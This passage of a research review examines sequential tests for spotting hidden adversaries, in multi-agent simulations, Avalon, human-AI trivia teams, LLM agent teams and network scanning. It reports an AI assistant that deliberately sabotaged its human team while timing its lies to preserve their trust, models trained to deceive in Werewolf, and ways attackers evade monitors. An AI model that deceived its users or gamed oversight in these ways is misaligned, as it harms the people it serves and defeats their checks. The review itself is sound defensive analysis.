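Unlike BAE, the detector scores each teammate separately and doesn't assume how many are compromised. When two teammates were compromised at once, its AUC was still at least 0.98 in both games tested, even though a detection counted only if it caught both teammates.

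*BARD-MARL* (2026) tries to detect compromised agents in a traffic-light simulation where each agent controls one intersection. Its detector labels the agents after examining a complete run, so the paper can measure accuracy but not detection delay.

### From simulated teammates to real ones

Honest teammates are unusually easy to model in these simulations. Kazari and colleagues trained each team, froze its policies, and then trained the detector on thousands of games played by those same agents. In soccer and predator-prey, the observer had an exact formula for the honest policy. A detector trained this way might flag an honest newcomer that had learned the task differently. None of these experiments includes such a newcomer, or a teammate that improves with practice, whose behaviour would slowly drift away from the recorded games.

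The researchers also designed the saboteurs. BAE's impostor plans as if nobody were looking for it, so it doesn't try to appear helpful. The detector-aware attackers try to hide, but how well they do depends on their training. Training produced a harmful and well-hidden attack in only one of the four games tested in 2023. The failures in the other three are weaker evidence than that success, because a better learning algorithm might find such an attack in those games too.

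Low false alarm rates are especially hard to establish. A detector that raises no false alarms in 500 honest games could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 0.6% per game, at 95% confidence. The earlier example with one adversary per hundred teammates needed a rate of 0.05%, and confirming that would take about 6,000 honest games without a false alarm.

Kazari and colleagues also report their rates per game. If games are independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per game has a 63% chance of wrongly accusing an honest teammate at least once in 100 games. Gauthier and colleagues' threshold can limit the chance of a false accusation across all 100 games if the observer carries the likelihood ratio from one game to the next instead of resetting it.

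## Hidden-role games and human observers

People judge each other's objectives without calculating likelihood ratios. Psychologists first used simple animations to test how closely these judgements follow the evidence. Hidden-role games add real people who try to deceive the observer.

### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, showed 20 adults short animations of two agents, Small and Large, in a grid maze with a flower and a tree. Small tried to reach one of the two objects, but about 40% of its moves failed. Large's moves never failed, and it could push Small. Large's goal was either to reach an object itself or to help or hinder Small.

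A single weight, w, separates helping from hindering:

Large's reward = w × (Small's expected reward) − cost of Large's action

The value of w is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. In the model, Large follows a noisily rational policy with κ = 2. The model starts with equal probabilities for the four possible goals and updates them using the likelihood of each action. Ullman and colleagues call this inverse planning because it works backwards from actions to goals.

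Each of the 24 scenes lasted 16 frames, and participants saw four versions that stopped at different points. After each clip they chose Large's most likely goal and rated their confidence. In one scene, Large walks over both objects during the first seven frames, so it could want either of them. It then steps off and blocks Small's path. Participants and the model both treated that one step as strong evidence of hindering.

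Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a model that weights ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. They fitted the weights to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with those answers.

| Judgements compared | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Helping or hindering, among social goals | 0.73 | 0.44 |
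| All four goals, full videos only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cue model could usually detect that Large had a social goal, but not whether the goal was friendly. It also did badly on new kinds of scene. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder and tested it on scenes with one, the correlation fell to 0.42.

People therefore seem to give actions roughly the weight that the theory recommends, and to stay undecided while the actions fit several goals. But these results are averages over 20 people, which can hide disagreement between them. Participants also saw the clips in random order, with new colours each time, so they judged each clip separately instead of updating an earlier opinion. And because they had to answer after every clip, the experiment doesn't show when they would have been ready to accuse Large.

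In one scene, Small is about to reach the flower when Large pushes Small one step closer and then walks off to the tree. People saw this as helping, but the model did not, because Small hardly needed the push and a helper could have saved effort by standing still. Moving has a cost of 1 and staying has a cost of 0.1, so at κ = 2 a pointless step is about one-sixth as likely as staying put. People seem to give credit for friendly gestures that an efficient helper would skip.

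*PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) tested more complicated scenes, in which agents with limited vision push objects around a room. People correctly classified 99% of the relationships as friendly, neutral or adversarial. An inverse-planning program classified 88% correctly, and two neural networks classified 77% and 61% correctly.

More recent evidence gives visual cues a larger role. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports brain scans of 25 people watching ten-second videos from the PHASE collection. In both of the main brain regions studied, an inverse-planning model and a neural network that tracks only visual features each explained some activity that the other did not. The match with the visual network peaked in the early to middle part of the videos, while the match with inverse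 planning kept rising. This would fit an observer who forms a quick impression and then reasons about goals as evidence builds up. However, the timing analysis was exploratory, and in one of the two regions the difference fell just short of significance.

### Helpers who don't look helpful

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the *Help or Hinder* model to animate a robot and a weaker partner. When the robot followed the best policy for helping, only 6% of viewers on average said it was helping. When it followed the best policy for hindering, 29% recognised that it was hindering. An efficient helper often has nothing to do, for example because its partner has already reached the goal, so it looks indifferent.

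Chandra and colleagues then chose animations that would convince a simulated observer. With these, 73% of viewers recognised helping and 62% recognised hindering. The 98 viewers did not know there were two kinds of animation. The program also chose the starting positions and which of the partner's moves succeeded, so a real agent would have less control over how its behaviour looked to observers.

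The same method can make a hinderer look helpful. In one animation, the robot pushes its partner to the goal, then keeps pushing until the partner is trapped against a wall. Viewers were not tested on this scene, but it shows how an adversary can plan its actions around what an observer will infer. An observer that stops suspecting teammates once they look helpful could stop suspecting this robot while still suspecting an efficient helper.

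### Avalon and its 60 role assignments

The Resistance: Avalon is a board game about finding hidden adversaries. In the five-player version, three players are loyal and two are spies who know each other. One loyal player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are, and one spy is the Assassin.

The game has up to five missions, for teams of two, three, two, three and three players. A player proposes a team and everyone votes on it openly. If a majority approves, the team members secretly choose "pass" or "fail". Loyal players must choose "pass", but spies can choose either, and a single "fail" makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many team members chose "fail", but not who they were. The spies win if three missions fail. If three missions pass, the loyal players win unless the Assassin then identifies Merlin.

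There are 10 possible pairs of spies, three possible Merlins for each pair, and two possible Assassins, which makes 60 role assignments. An outside observer starts by giving each assignment a probability of 1/60, so each player has a 40% chance of being a spy.

Suppose players A and B go on the first mission, and it fails with one "fail" vote. Also suppose that spies choose "fail" 70% of the time, independently of each other. The ten pairs of spies fall into three groups:

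| Spies | Number of pairs | Probability of one "fail" | Belief in each pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 1 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 9% |
| One of A and B, and one other player | 6 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Neither A nor B | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The failure rules out 18 of the 60 assignments. Adding up the probabilities of the remaining pairs that include A gives a 55% chance that A is a spy, and B has the same chance. For C, D and E, the chance falls to 30%. If A is loyal, A learns much more than the outside observer, because A knows the "fail" vote must have come from B.

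Votes on the proposed team add weaker evidence. Suppose D voted to send A and B, and that a spy in D's position would do so 80% of the time and a loyal player 50% of the time. D's vote multiplies the odds that D is a spy by 1.6, which raises the probability from 30% to 41%.

### DeepRole

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole, an early program that played Avalon well with people. It learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. During play, it searched ahead for good strategies, using neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning from later positions.

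DeepRole updates its belief in each role assignment r by

belief(r) ∝ prior(r) × possible(r) × Πᵢ πᵢ(actions of player i | r)

Here πᵢ is the strategy that DeepRole calculates for player i, and possible(r) is 1 if the assignment r fits the history of the game and 0 if it doesn't.

The product must be combined with possible(r) because it treats each player separately. If A and B are both loyal, each passes the mission with probability 1, so the product gives full weight to an assignment that could not have produced a failure. In the worked example, leaving out possible(r) would put 39% of the belief on impossible assignments, and A's chance of being a spy would fall from 40% to 33% after A's mission failed. In simulated tournaments, the version of DeepRole without possible(r) was the weakest.

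Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 games on a website where DeepRole played with people. The human players could chat, while DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. In games with four humans, DeepRole won more often than a human in the fifth seat:

| Role of the fifth player | DeepRole | Human |
|---|---|---|
| All roles | 60.0% (80 games) | 48.1% |
| Loyal | 51.4% (37 games) | 40.3% |
| Spy | 67.4% (43 games) | 59.7% |

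The overall gap of 11.9 points is about two standard errors, but part of it comes from luck with the roles. Spies win more often, and DeepRole was a spy in 54% of these games instead of the usual 40%. Correcting for this lowers its win rate to about 58% and the gap to 1.7 standard errors. The gap for loyal players, who have to find the spies, is only 1.3 standard errors. Firmer evidence comes from games with four copies of DeepRole, where a fifth copy won 46.9% of the time and a human won 38.8% of 1,451 games. But those humans had to work with silent partners that all played the same way.

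### Passing missions and learning who the spies are

As a loyal player among four humans, DeepRole quickly identified the spies in games where three missions passed, but often had not identified them in games where three missions failed. One explanation is that a player who knows who the spies are can keep them off the team.

Successful missions are also informative. If A, B and C are loyal and pass a three-player mission together, the probability of the true pair of spies, D and E, rises from 10% to 33%, again assuming that spies choose "fail" 70% of the time. If A, B and D go instead, and D makes the mission fail, that probability rises only to 13%. The failure rules out only C and E, leaving nine possible pairs, while the pass favors the one pair that was entirely absent from the mission.

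Serrino and colleagues also had DeepRole watch games between humans without playing. Its belief still settled on the true roles faster in games where three missions passed, although it could not have affected the result. The human players might have learned from the same evidence and picked better teams, or careless spies might have exposed themselves and lost. An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the mission teams in advance, so that nobody's beliefs could affect who went on each mission.

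### Why a spy may pass a mission

A spy has little reason to make every mission fail. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated optimal play for Avalon with five and six players, assuming that players can send private messages and that the spies know the loyal players' strategy and respond to it as well as possible.

In the five-player game without Merlin, the loyal players win 30% of the time. Carminati and colleagues prove that this rate doesn't change if both two-player missions pass automatically. The loyal players then need only one of the three larger missions to pass. Each larger mission is in effect a guess at which three players are loyal, and with three guesses among ten possible trios, the chance of success is 3/10.

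Spies gain nothing by making a two-player mission fail, because the loyal players can choose three trios in advance. They send members of the first trio until a mission fails, then members of the second, then members of the third. The spies win only if all three trios contain a spy, and an early failure only eliminates the first trio sooner.

Passing a mission also helps a spy when the observer expects spies to make missions fail. If A and B pass the first mission, an observer who assumes spies fail it 70% of the time lowers its suspicion of A from 40% to 20%. If spies always pass this mission, the correct figure is still 40%. The mission is then goal-ambiguous, and an observer who treats it as evidence of loyalty rewards the spy for imitating a loyal player. Under this kind of optimal play, votes on teams give no evidence either, because everyone votes for the planned team.

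Adding Merlin raises the loyal players' chance of winning to two in three. Merlin can tell them who the spies are, so three missions always pass, but the Assassin has a one-in-three chance of guessing which loyal player is Merlin. Human players on the DeepRole website won only 40% of their games as loyal players, though they didn't have the private messages the calculation assumes.

Merlin also has to hide what they know, so an observer can't assume that every loyal player picks the best team for the mission. *InMind* (2025) recorded six-player games between experienced humans. In the 22 games that reached the Assassin's guess, the guess was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four loyal players. With so few games, the difference could be due to chance.

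### Language models at the table

Language models can read the conversation that DeepRole ignored, but they don't always combine evidence correctly. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) tests them on a puzzle with five players and two spies. Alice and Bob's mission failed, and so did Carol and Dave's. Each mission must have included a spy, so Eve must be loyal. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong. One answer printed in the paper gave every player a 50% chance of being a spy.

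Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built GRAIL, which leaves most of the inference to a separate probability model. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 games estimates each player's role from the teams, votes and mission results. The language model processes the conversation and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should rise, fall or stay the same. The probability model combines both outputs with the rule that there are exactly two spies.

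In six-player games without Merlin, teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of the time against four kinds of spy team, compared with 71% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1. Each figure comes from 80 games, which is too few to tell whether the difference is real. GRAIL generated less than a tenth as much text as DeepSeek-R1. In a study with novice human players, GRAIL won 67% of its games.

GRAIL computes its belief about each player by comparing the most probable role assignment in which that player is a spy with the most probable one in which the player is loyal. This helps it choose a team, but an observer who needs a particular false accusation rate should add up the probabilities of all the assignments. In the worked example, comparing only the most probable assignments would make all five players look equally suspicious after the failed mission, although the correct probabilities of being a spy are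 55% for A and B and 30% for the others.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small language models could learn to interpret evidence better. Rewarding a model only for winning didn't work reliably. A player can reason well and still lose, so winning or losing is weak evidence of which judgements were right. The main exception in Avalon was the Assassin, whose success often depends on one inference, which player is Merlin.

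Rewarding the models for correctly identifying players' teams worked better. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at successive missions in Avalon.

| Mission | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 71% |
| Second | 48% | 85% |
| Third | 41% | 80% |

Before training, the model became less accurate as evidence accumulated. After training, it was more accurate at the later missions than at the first. But a model could score fairly well on accuracy without distinguishing between players, because calling everyone loyal would be right for 60% of players in a standard five-player game and 67% in a six-player one.

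Zhang and colleagues also trained whole teams on complete games, with rewards for identifying roles and for influencing votes. In Avalon, the win rate rose from near zero to between 65% and 75%. In nine-player Werewolf, where villagers vote to remove suspected werewolves, the trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine different opponent models. They scored only 0.52 to 0.64 for identifying roles, where 1 is perfect. A team can evidently win without identifying every player correctly, so its win rate is a poor guide to how many villagers it wrongly suspects.

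Persuasion can make a mistaken suspicion more harmful. One untrained model's win rate in Werewolf fell from 21% to 12% when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to plan how to influence other players without also prompting it to work out their roles. With both prompts, it won 34% of games. Training can also improve deception. In another version of Werewolf, they taught models to protect a hidden werewolf by steering votes towards someone else, and most models got better at it.

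### How Avalon differs from a working team

Avalon's spies are harder to detect than most of the simulated saboteurs because they know each other and can adapt to what the loyal players believe. Human players also make mistakes, bluff and use strategies that no designer has programmed.

In other ways, Avalon makes detection easier. Everyone knows there are exactly two spies, so evidence against one player helps clear the others. In the worked example, suspicion of C fell from 40% to 30% even though C had done nothing. If each player had an independent 40% chance of being a spy, C's probability would have stayed the same.

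Loyal players in Avalon also never make a mission fail by mistake. Suppose instead that 1% of teammates are adversarial and honest ones spoil a joint task 20% of the time. If A and B work together and exactly one of them spoils the task, the probability that A is adversarial rises only from 1% to 1.9%, compared with 55% in Avalon.

The games are also short. Suppose A, B and C are loyal and the first three missions pass, with A and B on the first and third and A, B and C on the second. If spies again choose "fail" 70% of the time, an observer relying only on these results would be 58% sure who the spies were, and there would be no more missions. Players don't need to be surer than that, because they only have to choose a team for the next mission. Leaving out a loyal player may cause that mission to fail, but the player can join a later one and starts the next game with a clean record.

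A team that removes people permanently needs a stricter measure than the win rate. Researchers could count how many loyal players in recorded games DeepRole assigned, at any point, at least a 95% probability of being spies.

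## Language models as observers of a team

In the Avalon experiments, language models judged other players while playing the game themselves, but a language model can also watch a team from outside. The most direct test of this uses recordings of people working with an AI assistant that turned against them.

### An assistant that changes sides

The recordings come from *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025; final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, 2026), a study of 75 university students in 25 teams of three, each team with an AI assistant. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. In every round, the players answered a question separately, saw the assistant's answer and talked it over. Each player then divided points among the four team members, including the assistant, according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points given to members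 with the right answer, and everyone then learned the right answer.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. It predicted how a lie would affect the players' trust, and sometimes told the truth to preserve it. In 13 teams it made these predictions with a neural network and lowered scores significantly. In the other 12 it used a simpler psychological model, and any effect on scores could have been chance (p = 0.12). Players gave the assistant fewer points as its mistakes mounted, but only after it had done significant harm.

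In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) showed these recordings to four OpenAI models. The models saw the chat, the number of the option each member chose and the division of points, but not the questions or the text of the options. They had to label stretches of ten, five or one rounds as helpful or malicious. Half of the longer stretches came from each phase, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on those.

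| Model | Accuracy, ten rounds | Accuracy, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% | 50.0% (without reasoning) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | not reported | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | not reported |

The paper's margins of about two points or less probably reflect variation between repeated runs. With only 50 ten-round samples, the sampling error is about 11 points either way, so the results can't show whether ten rounds are better than five. More information didn't always help. When Musaffar and colleagues hid the difficulty of the questions and the division of points, o3 did worse but the other three models did better.

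If o3 were wrong equally often about cooperative and adversarial teammates, its "malicious" verdict based on ten rounds would provide log(0.82/0.18), or 1.5 nats, of evidence. That is a third of the 4.55 nats needed for an accusation at a 1% false accusation rate and a 5% miss rate.

When judging single rounds, every model labelled everything helpful, so its labels would provide no evidence however many rounds it watched. Musaffar and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 50 rounds from three teams and tested it on the other 22. The fine-tuned model flagged every round in which the assistant attacked (100% recall) and 17.8% of the rounds in which it did not.

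### A simpler explanation for the flags

An observer could get almost exactly these figures by flagging every wrong answer. If each of the assistant's attacks, which came in 260 of the 375 late rounds, was a wrong answer, this rule would catch them all. It would also flag the quarter of the 250 helpful rounds in which the assistant made an honest mistake, or about 62 of the 365 rounds without an attack (17%).

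The paper says that the observers could not see the correct answers, but its description of the data and the prompt in its appendix both include them. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned only to compare the assistant's choice with the correct answer. This would still be useful when an observer finds out who was right, as the players did, but it would not show that a model can recognise hostility from behaviour alone.

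Counting wrong answers might be more accurate than using the larger models. An observer that called the assistant malicious after five or more wrong answers in ten would be right about 93% of the time if the answers were independent. Musaffar and colleagues write that simple heuristics don't easily identify this behaviour, so the rule may be less accurate on the real answers.

### Three flags and out

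Musaffar and colleagues count single-round flags and call the assistant malicious once the count passes a threshold. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three. They write that the count must exceed the threshold, which could mean four flags, so the table covers both three and four. It shows how often an honest assistant would be called malicious if each round independently had a 17.8% chance of a false flag.

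| Rounds watched | Accused at three flags | Accused at four flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 15 | 52% | 27% |
| 20 | 72% | 49% |
| 25 | 85% | 67% |

The flag count never falls, so an honest assistant that plays for long enough is certain to be accused. The third false flag comes after 17 rounds on average. If the false flags were honest mistakes, they all came from the helpful phase, where the false-flag rate would be about 25% per round. At that rate, the three-flag rule would accuse nearly half of honest assistants within ten rounds.

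It is hard to reconcile independent errors with accuracy that peaks at three flags. A hostile assistant would collect about 11 flags in 15 rounds, so an observer could wait for five flags and still catch nearly all hostile assistants. It would then accuse only 2% of honest assistants within ten rounds, so its accuracy should be higher than at three flags. False flags may cluster in certain teams, or the 78% may measure something other than ten helpful rounds against 15 hostile ones.

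### Adding up the same flags

A log-likelihood sum would also count the rounds without a flag. The obvious way to build one is to use the measured recall, which is 1, as the probability of a flag under the adversarial hypothesis. A flag then adds log(1/0.178), or 1.73 nats, but a round without a flag adds log(0/0.822), which is minus infinity. A single round without a flag would therefore classify the assistant as cooperative permanently, regardless of how many flags followed.

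There are two mistakes in that calculation. First, a recall of 100% in a test is only an estimate. The test set contained about 225 attacks, and a model that misses one attack in 100 would still have a 10% chance of catching them all. Second, a hostile assistant doesn't attack in every round. This one attacked in 69% of its hostile rounds.

With a recall of 99% and an attack rate of 69%, a hostile assistant receives a flag in 74% of rounds:

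0.69 × 0.99 + 0.31 × 0.178 = 0.74

A flag then adds log(0.74/0.178), or 1.43 nats, and a round without one subtracts 1.15. Three flags in the first three rounds give +4.3 nats, just below the threshold for an accusation. Three flags in ten rounds give −3.8, so an honest assistant is about 45 times more likely than a hostile one to produce that record. The three-flag rule leads to an accusation in both cases.

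By Wald's approximation, the sum would need about 5.5 rounds to detect an assistant that was hostile from the start. The three-flag rule would take about four but would produce many more false accusations.

The sum still treats rounds as independent, but a team whose chat confuses the model could produce one false flag after another. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a test that Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that avoids this assumption. A second model scores a language model's work after each step. E-valuator divides the probability of the whole series of scores among failed runs by its probability among successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. The test is anytime-valid if these probabilities are exact, but in practice it has to estimate them from past runs, which weakens the guarantee. It also tests for failure, so an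 observer would need recordings of hostile runs to test for hostility instead.

### The turn at round 11

The basic theory assumes that the suspect's objective stays the same, but this assistant changed sides after ten rounds. An SPRT would usually judge it cooperative after about four rounds. That would be correct at the time, but the observer would stop watching before the attack began.

Removing the lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Over ten helpful rounds, the sum falls to about −7 on average. The assistant must then produce 11.6 nats of evidence to reach log(1/α), which is 4.61 for an α of 1%. This takes about 15 rounds, the entire hostile phase.

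CUSUM, which resets a negative sum to zero, would need only about six rounds after the turn to raise an alarm. With the same threshold, its chance of a false alarm during the ten helpful rounds is at most 10%. The three-flag rule also reacts quickly, partly because an average of 1.8 false flags have already accumulated by the start of round 11.

### Detectors for teams of language-model agents

Other researchers have built detectors for teams in which every member is a language model. They plant agents that mislead or obstruct the others, then measure how often a detector finds them.

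- AcMAS, the detector from Xu and colleagues that corrects agents instead of removing them, compares an agent's internal activations with their normal average.
- Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, use a small language model to score each message in a debate.
- Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, build a personality profile of each agent from its dialogue. Their system, AgentXposed, questions an agent whose profile shifts.
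- Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, have language models check the instructions that agents send one another, and keep a trust score for each agent.

| Detector | Attackers caught | False alarms | Use of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 92–95% | 4–7% | Judges each step separately |
| SentinelNet | 86–91% | 8–13% | One low ranking leads to a permanent ban |
| AgentXposed | 56–78% if covert | 16–25% of its accusations are wrong | Compares an agent with its earlier profile |
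| DynaTrust | 92.4% of attacks blocked | 2.2% of harmless tasks | Adds up verdicts in a trust score |

These rates measure different things under different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. AgentXposed's false alarm figure also depends on how common attackers were in its tests.

Even the best single flag is too weak to support an accusation at error rates of 1% and 5%. At its most accurate, AcMAS catches 95% of compromised agents with a 4% false alarm rate, so one flag provides 3.2 nats of evidence. Two independent flags would be enough. If the false alarm rate is 5% at each step, an honest agent has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 steps.

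SentinelNet's rule is stricter. Each round, it ranks the agents by the quality of their messages and permanently blocks a preset number of the lowest-ranked. Feng and Pan tested teams of eight with three attackers. In a team with no attackers, the rule would still block honest agents, because some agents always rank lowest.

Accumulating flags helps only if they carry evidence. Xu and colleagues also tested G-Safeguard, a detector that analyses the network of messages between agents. When agents worked at their own pace instead of in fixed rounds, in several tests it flagged about half of the compromised agents and about half of the honest ones. At those rates, a flag provides almost no evidence about whether an agent is compromised, and even a thousand flags would not settle the question.

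AgentXposed compares each agent's current profile with its first one, so it suits an agent that changes sides, like the trivia assistant. If an agent was hostile from the start, its baseline profile could be hostile too. Covert attacks that only slowed the team down were the hardest to detect, with a recall of 56% to 64%. Long-winded caution is nearly a goal-ambiguous action, since honest agents also ask for extra checks.

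### A trust score as a sequential test

DynaTrust comes closest to a sequential test. Each safe verdict on an agent's instructions adds to the agent's credit, and each unsafe verdict adds a larger amount to its penalty. Trust is the credit divided by the sum of credit and penalty. The system replaces the agent with a clean copy when trust falls below 0.3, which happens when the penalty exceeds 7/3 times the credit.

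This condition can be rewritten as a running sum. Suppose all instructions have the same importance, a safe verdict adds 1 to the credit, and an unsafe one adds 10 to the penalty. Then each unsafe verdict raises the sum by 10, each safe one lowers it by 2.33, and the system acts when the sum crosses a fixed threshold. The one-sided version of Wald's test has the same form, but its steps come from the probabilities of each verdict under the two hypotheses, whereas DynaTrust's designers choose its steps.

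Li and colleagues found that a team completed more tasks successfully when DynaTrust accumulated evidence about each agent than when a zero-tolerance rule isolated agents at the first failed check. The zero-tolerance rule blocked 94.8% of attacks, slightly more than DynaTrust did, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. The team completed only 66.5% of its tasks successfully under that rule, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence.

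The trust score is a sum that never resets, so an agent can build up credit. With the weights above, an agent drifts away from the threshold if fewer than about 19% of its verdicts are unsafe. In a 100-turn example with 20 attacks, Li and colleagues' system, DynaTrust, did not replace the hostile agent until turn 69. DynaTrust can also block individual instructions while the agent stays in the team, which reduced the damage from the delay.

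### Keeping the arithmetic outside the model

It seems safer to have a language model judge each round and let a separate program add up the results, much as GRAIL did in Avalon, than to give the model the whole history and ask for one verdict. There is some evidence against relying on a single verdict. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models' changes of belief match Bayes' rule less well as an interaction goes on. In *Learning to Lie*, GPT-4o-mini divided the points in place of the players, and did about as well with the last three rounds as with the full history.

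Newer models may be better at this. OpenAI released all four models in the trivia test in 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with later ones. The nearest evidence is from *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), in which models used past interactions to pick the most reliable of four peers. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. One peer was always the right choice, so the task did not test whether models can recognise when nobody is hostile, as an observer of a team must.

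## Sequential tests on real computer networks

Computer security provides field data on tests like these. Attackers often begin by scanning a network, trying to connect to many of its addresses to find computers worth attacking. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses an SPRT called Threshold Random Walk (TRW) to decide whether a remote computer is a scanner.

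### Why failed connections are evidence

Legitimate users usually get an address from a link or a directory, so they nearly always reach a service that exists. A scanner tries addresses without this information, so most of its attempts fail. TRW considers only whether the first attempt to reach each local address succeeds, so a user who keeps retrying one dead server doesn't look like a scanner.

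Jung and colleagues assume that connection attempts succeed with probability 0.8 for a benign computer and 0.2 for a scanner. This matches the earlier example of a fully opposed teammate, with failed connections in place of harmful actions. Each failure multiplies the odds that the computer is a scanner by four, and each success divides them by four.

With both error rates set at 1%, the test classifies a computer as a scanner when the likelihood ratio reaches 99 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99. Three straight failed attempts give a ratio of only 64, but a fourth raises it to 256, which crosses the threshold. Four straight successes clear the computer. Wald's approximation gives an average of 5.4 attempts to detect a scanner, while the exact average for the random walk is 6.6.

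### Deciding who was really a scanner

Jung and colleagues tested TRW on 24-hour connection logs from two research centres, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). The LBL log covers 15.6 million incoming connections from 190,928 remote computers.

Nobody knew for certain which of these computers were scanners. Bro, an intrusion detection system that both sites ran, flagged 122 scanners at LBL and seven at ICSI, using a threshold of 20 local addresses. Other computers sent known worms or used ports that attackers favour. That left 116,386 unlabelled computers at LBL, most of which had failed to connect to either all or none of the addresses they tried. Jung and colleagues labelled those that failed at 80% or more of the addresses as suspected scanners and the rest as benign.

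They call this argument "nearly circular" because TRW tests for the same feature that defines a suspect. But the suspects tried about as many dead addresses as the known attackers did, which supports the argument.

### Results against older detectors

The table compares TRW at LBL with Bro and with Snort, which flags any computer that contacts five addresses within 60 seconds. The comparison leaves out worms, attacks on blocked ports, and computers that contacted fewer than four addresses.

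| | TRW | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 121 scanners that Bro had flagged | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Caught, of 692 suspected scanners | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Wrongly accused, of 2,811 benign computers | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses contacted before accusation | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The labels favour Bro in the first row and TRW in the second. The fairest comparison is how quickly each method detected the scanners in the first row, where TRW needed 4.0 addresses on average and Bro needed 21.4. At ICSI, TRW flagged 241 of 243 scanners and suspects and none of 96 benign computers, while Bro and Snort each flagged only seven of the scanners and suspects.

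TRW's false accusation rate at LBL was 1.1%, close to its 1% target. Nearly all the wrongly accused computers were web crawlers and proxies. Crawlers do scan, and a proxy combines the traffic of many users.

TRW needed an average of 4.1 attempts, fewer than the 6.6 predicted by its model, because real scanners failed far more often than the 80% of the time the model assumes. An average of 4.1 corresponds to a failure rate of about 99%. Only 4.5% of LBL's addresses had an active computer, so a random probe nearly always failed.

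Two features of the data make the results look better than they might elsewhere. First, most computers made too few attempts to test. Of 54,921 suspects at LBL, only 692 contacted four or more addresses, so TRW could not classify the other 99%. Second, because scanners made up 22% of the computers in the comparison, fewer than 4% of the flagged computers were innocent. With the same error rates and only 1% scanners, about half of the flagged computers would be innocent.

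### When honest computers fail too

Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, ran TRW on traffic from two universities. On the network that let users run any software, TRW flagged 5,071 remote computers as scanners, using the standard settings for error rates and success probabilities. At least 2,383 of them (47%) were probably not scanning, because they had tried to reach only services that existed at some point during the recording. Their connections often failed because the laptop offering the service was switched off or someone had closed the program. On the other network, which restricted what most users could install, the share of flagged computers that were probably not scanning was below 1%.

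The 1% target holds only if benign computers fail no more often than the test assumes. If they fail 40% of the time instead of 20%, their chance of being accused rises from 0.4% to 16%. Failures may also come in runs, for example when a file-sharing program works through an old list of addresses. Alsaleh and van Oorschot lowered the assumed success rate of benign computers from 0.8 to 0.6. This more than halved the number of accusations, but half of the remaining accusations were still false.

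Alsaleh and van Oorschot had more success with a revised test, STRW, which keeps a list of recently available services and ignores failed attempts to reach them. When the list covered one week, STRW raised 77% fewer false alarms on average, and about 16% of the computers it flagged were innocent. Some of this improvement comes from the evaluation method, because STRW's list closely resembles the one they used to decide which computers were innocent.

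### Evasion and revisions

An attacker who already knows some working servers can alternate between them and unknown addresses. Each success cancels a failure, so the sum never reaches either threshold. Connecting to four known servers first works even better, because the original TRW then classifies the attacker's computer as benign and stops monitoring it. Mell and Harang (2013), in *Limitations to Threshold Random Walk Scan Detection and Mitigating Enhancements*, report that an attacker who knows about TRW can scan a whole network at high speed from one address without being detected. With the three changes they propose, an attacker needs several cooperating computers to evade detection.

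*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) simplifies TRW for network hardware. Its detector never declares a host safe. It counts each host's failed connections minus its successful ones, which is equivalent to TRW's sum because all of TRW's steps are the same size. The count can't fall below −20, so past successes can offset only a limited number of later failures. The detector also removes one failure a minute from the count, so it misses very slow scanners.

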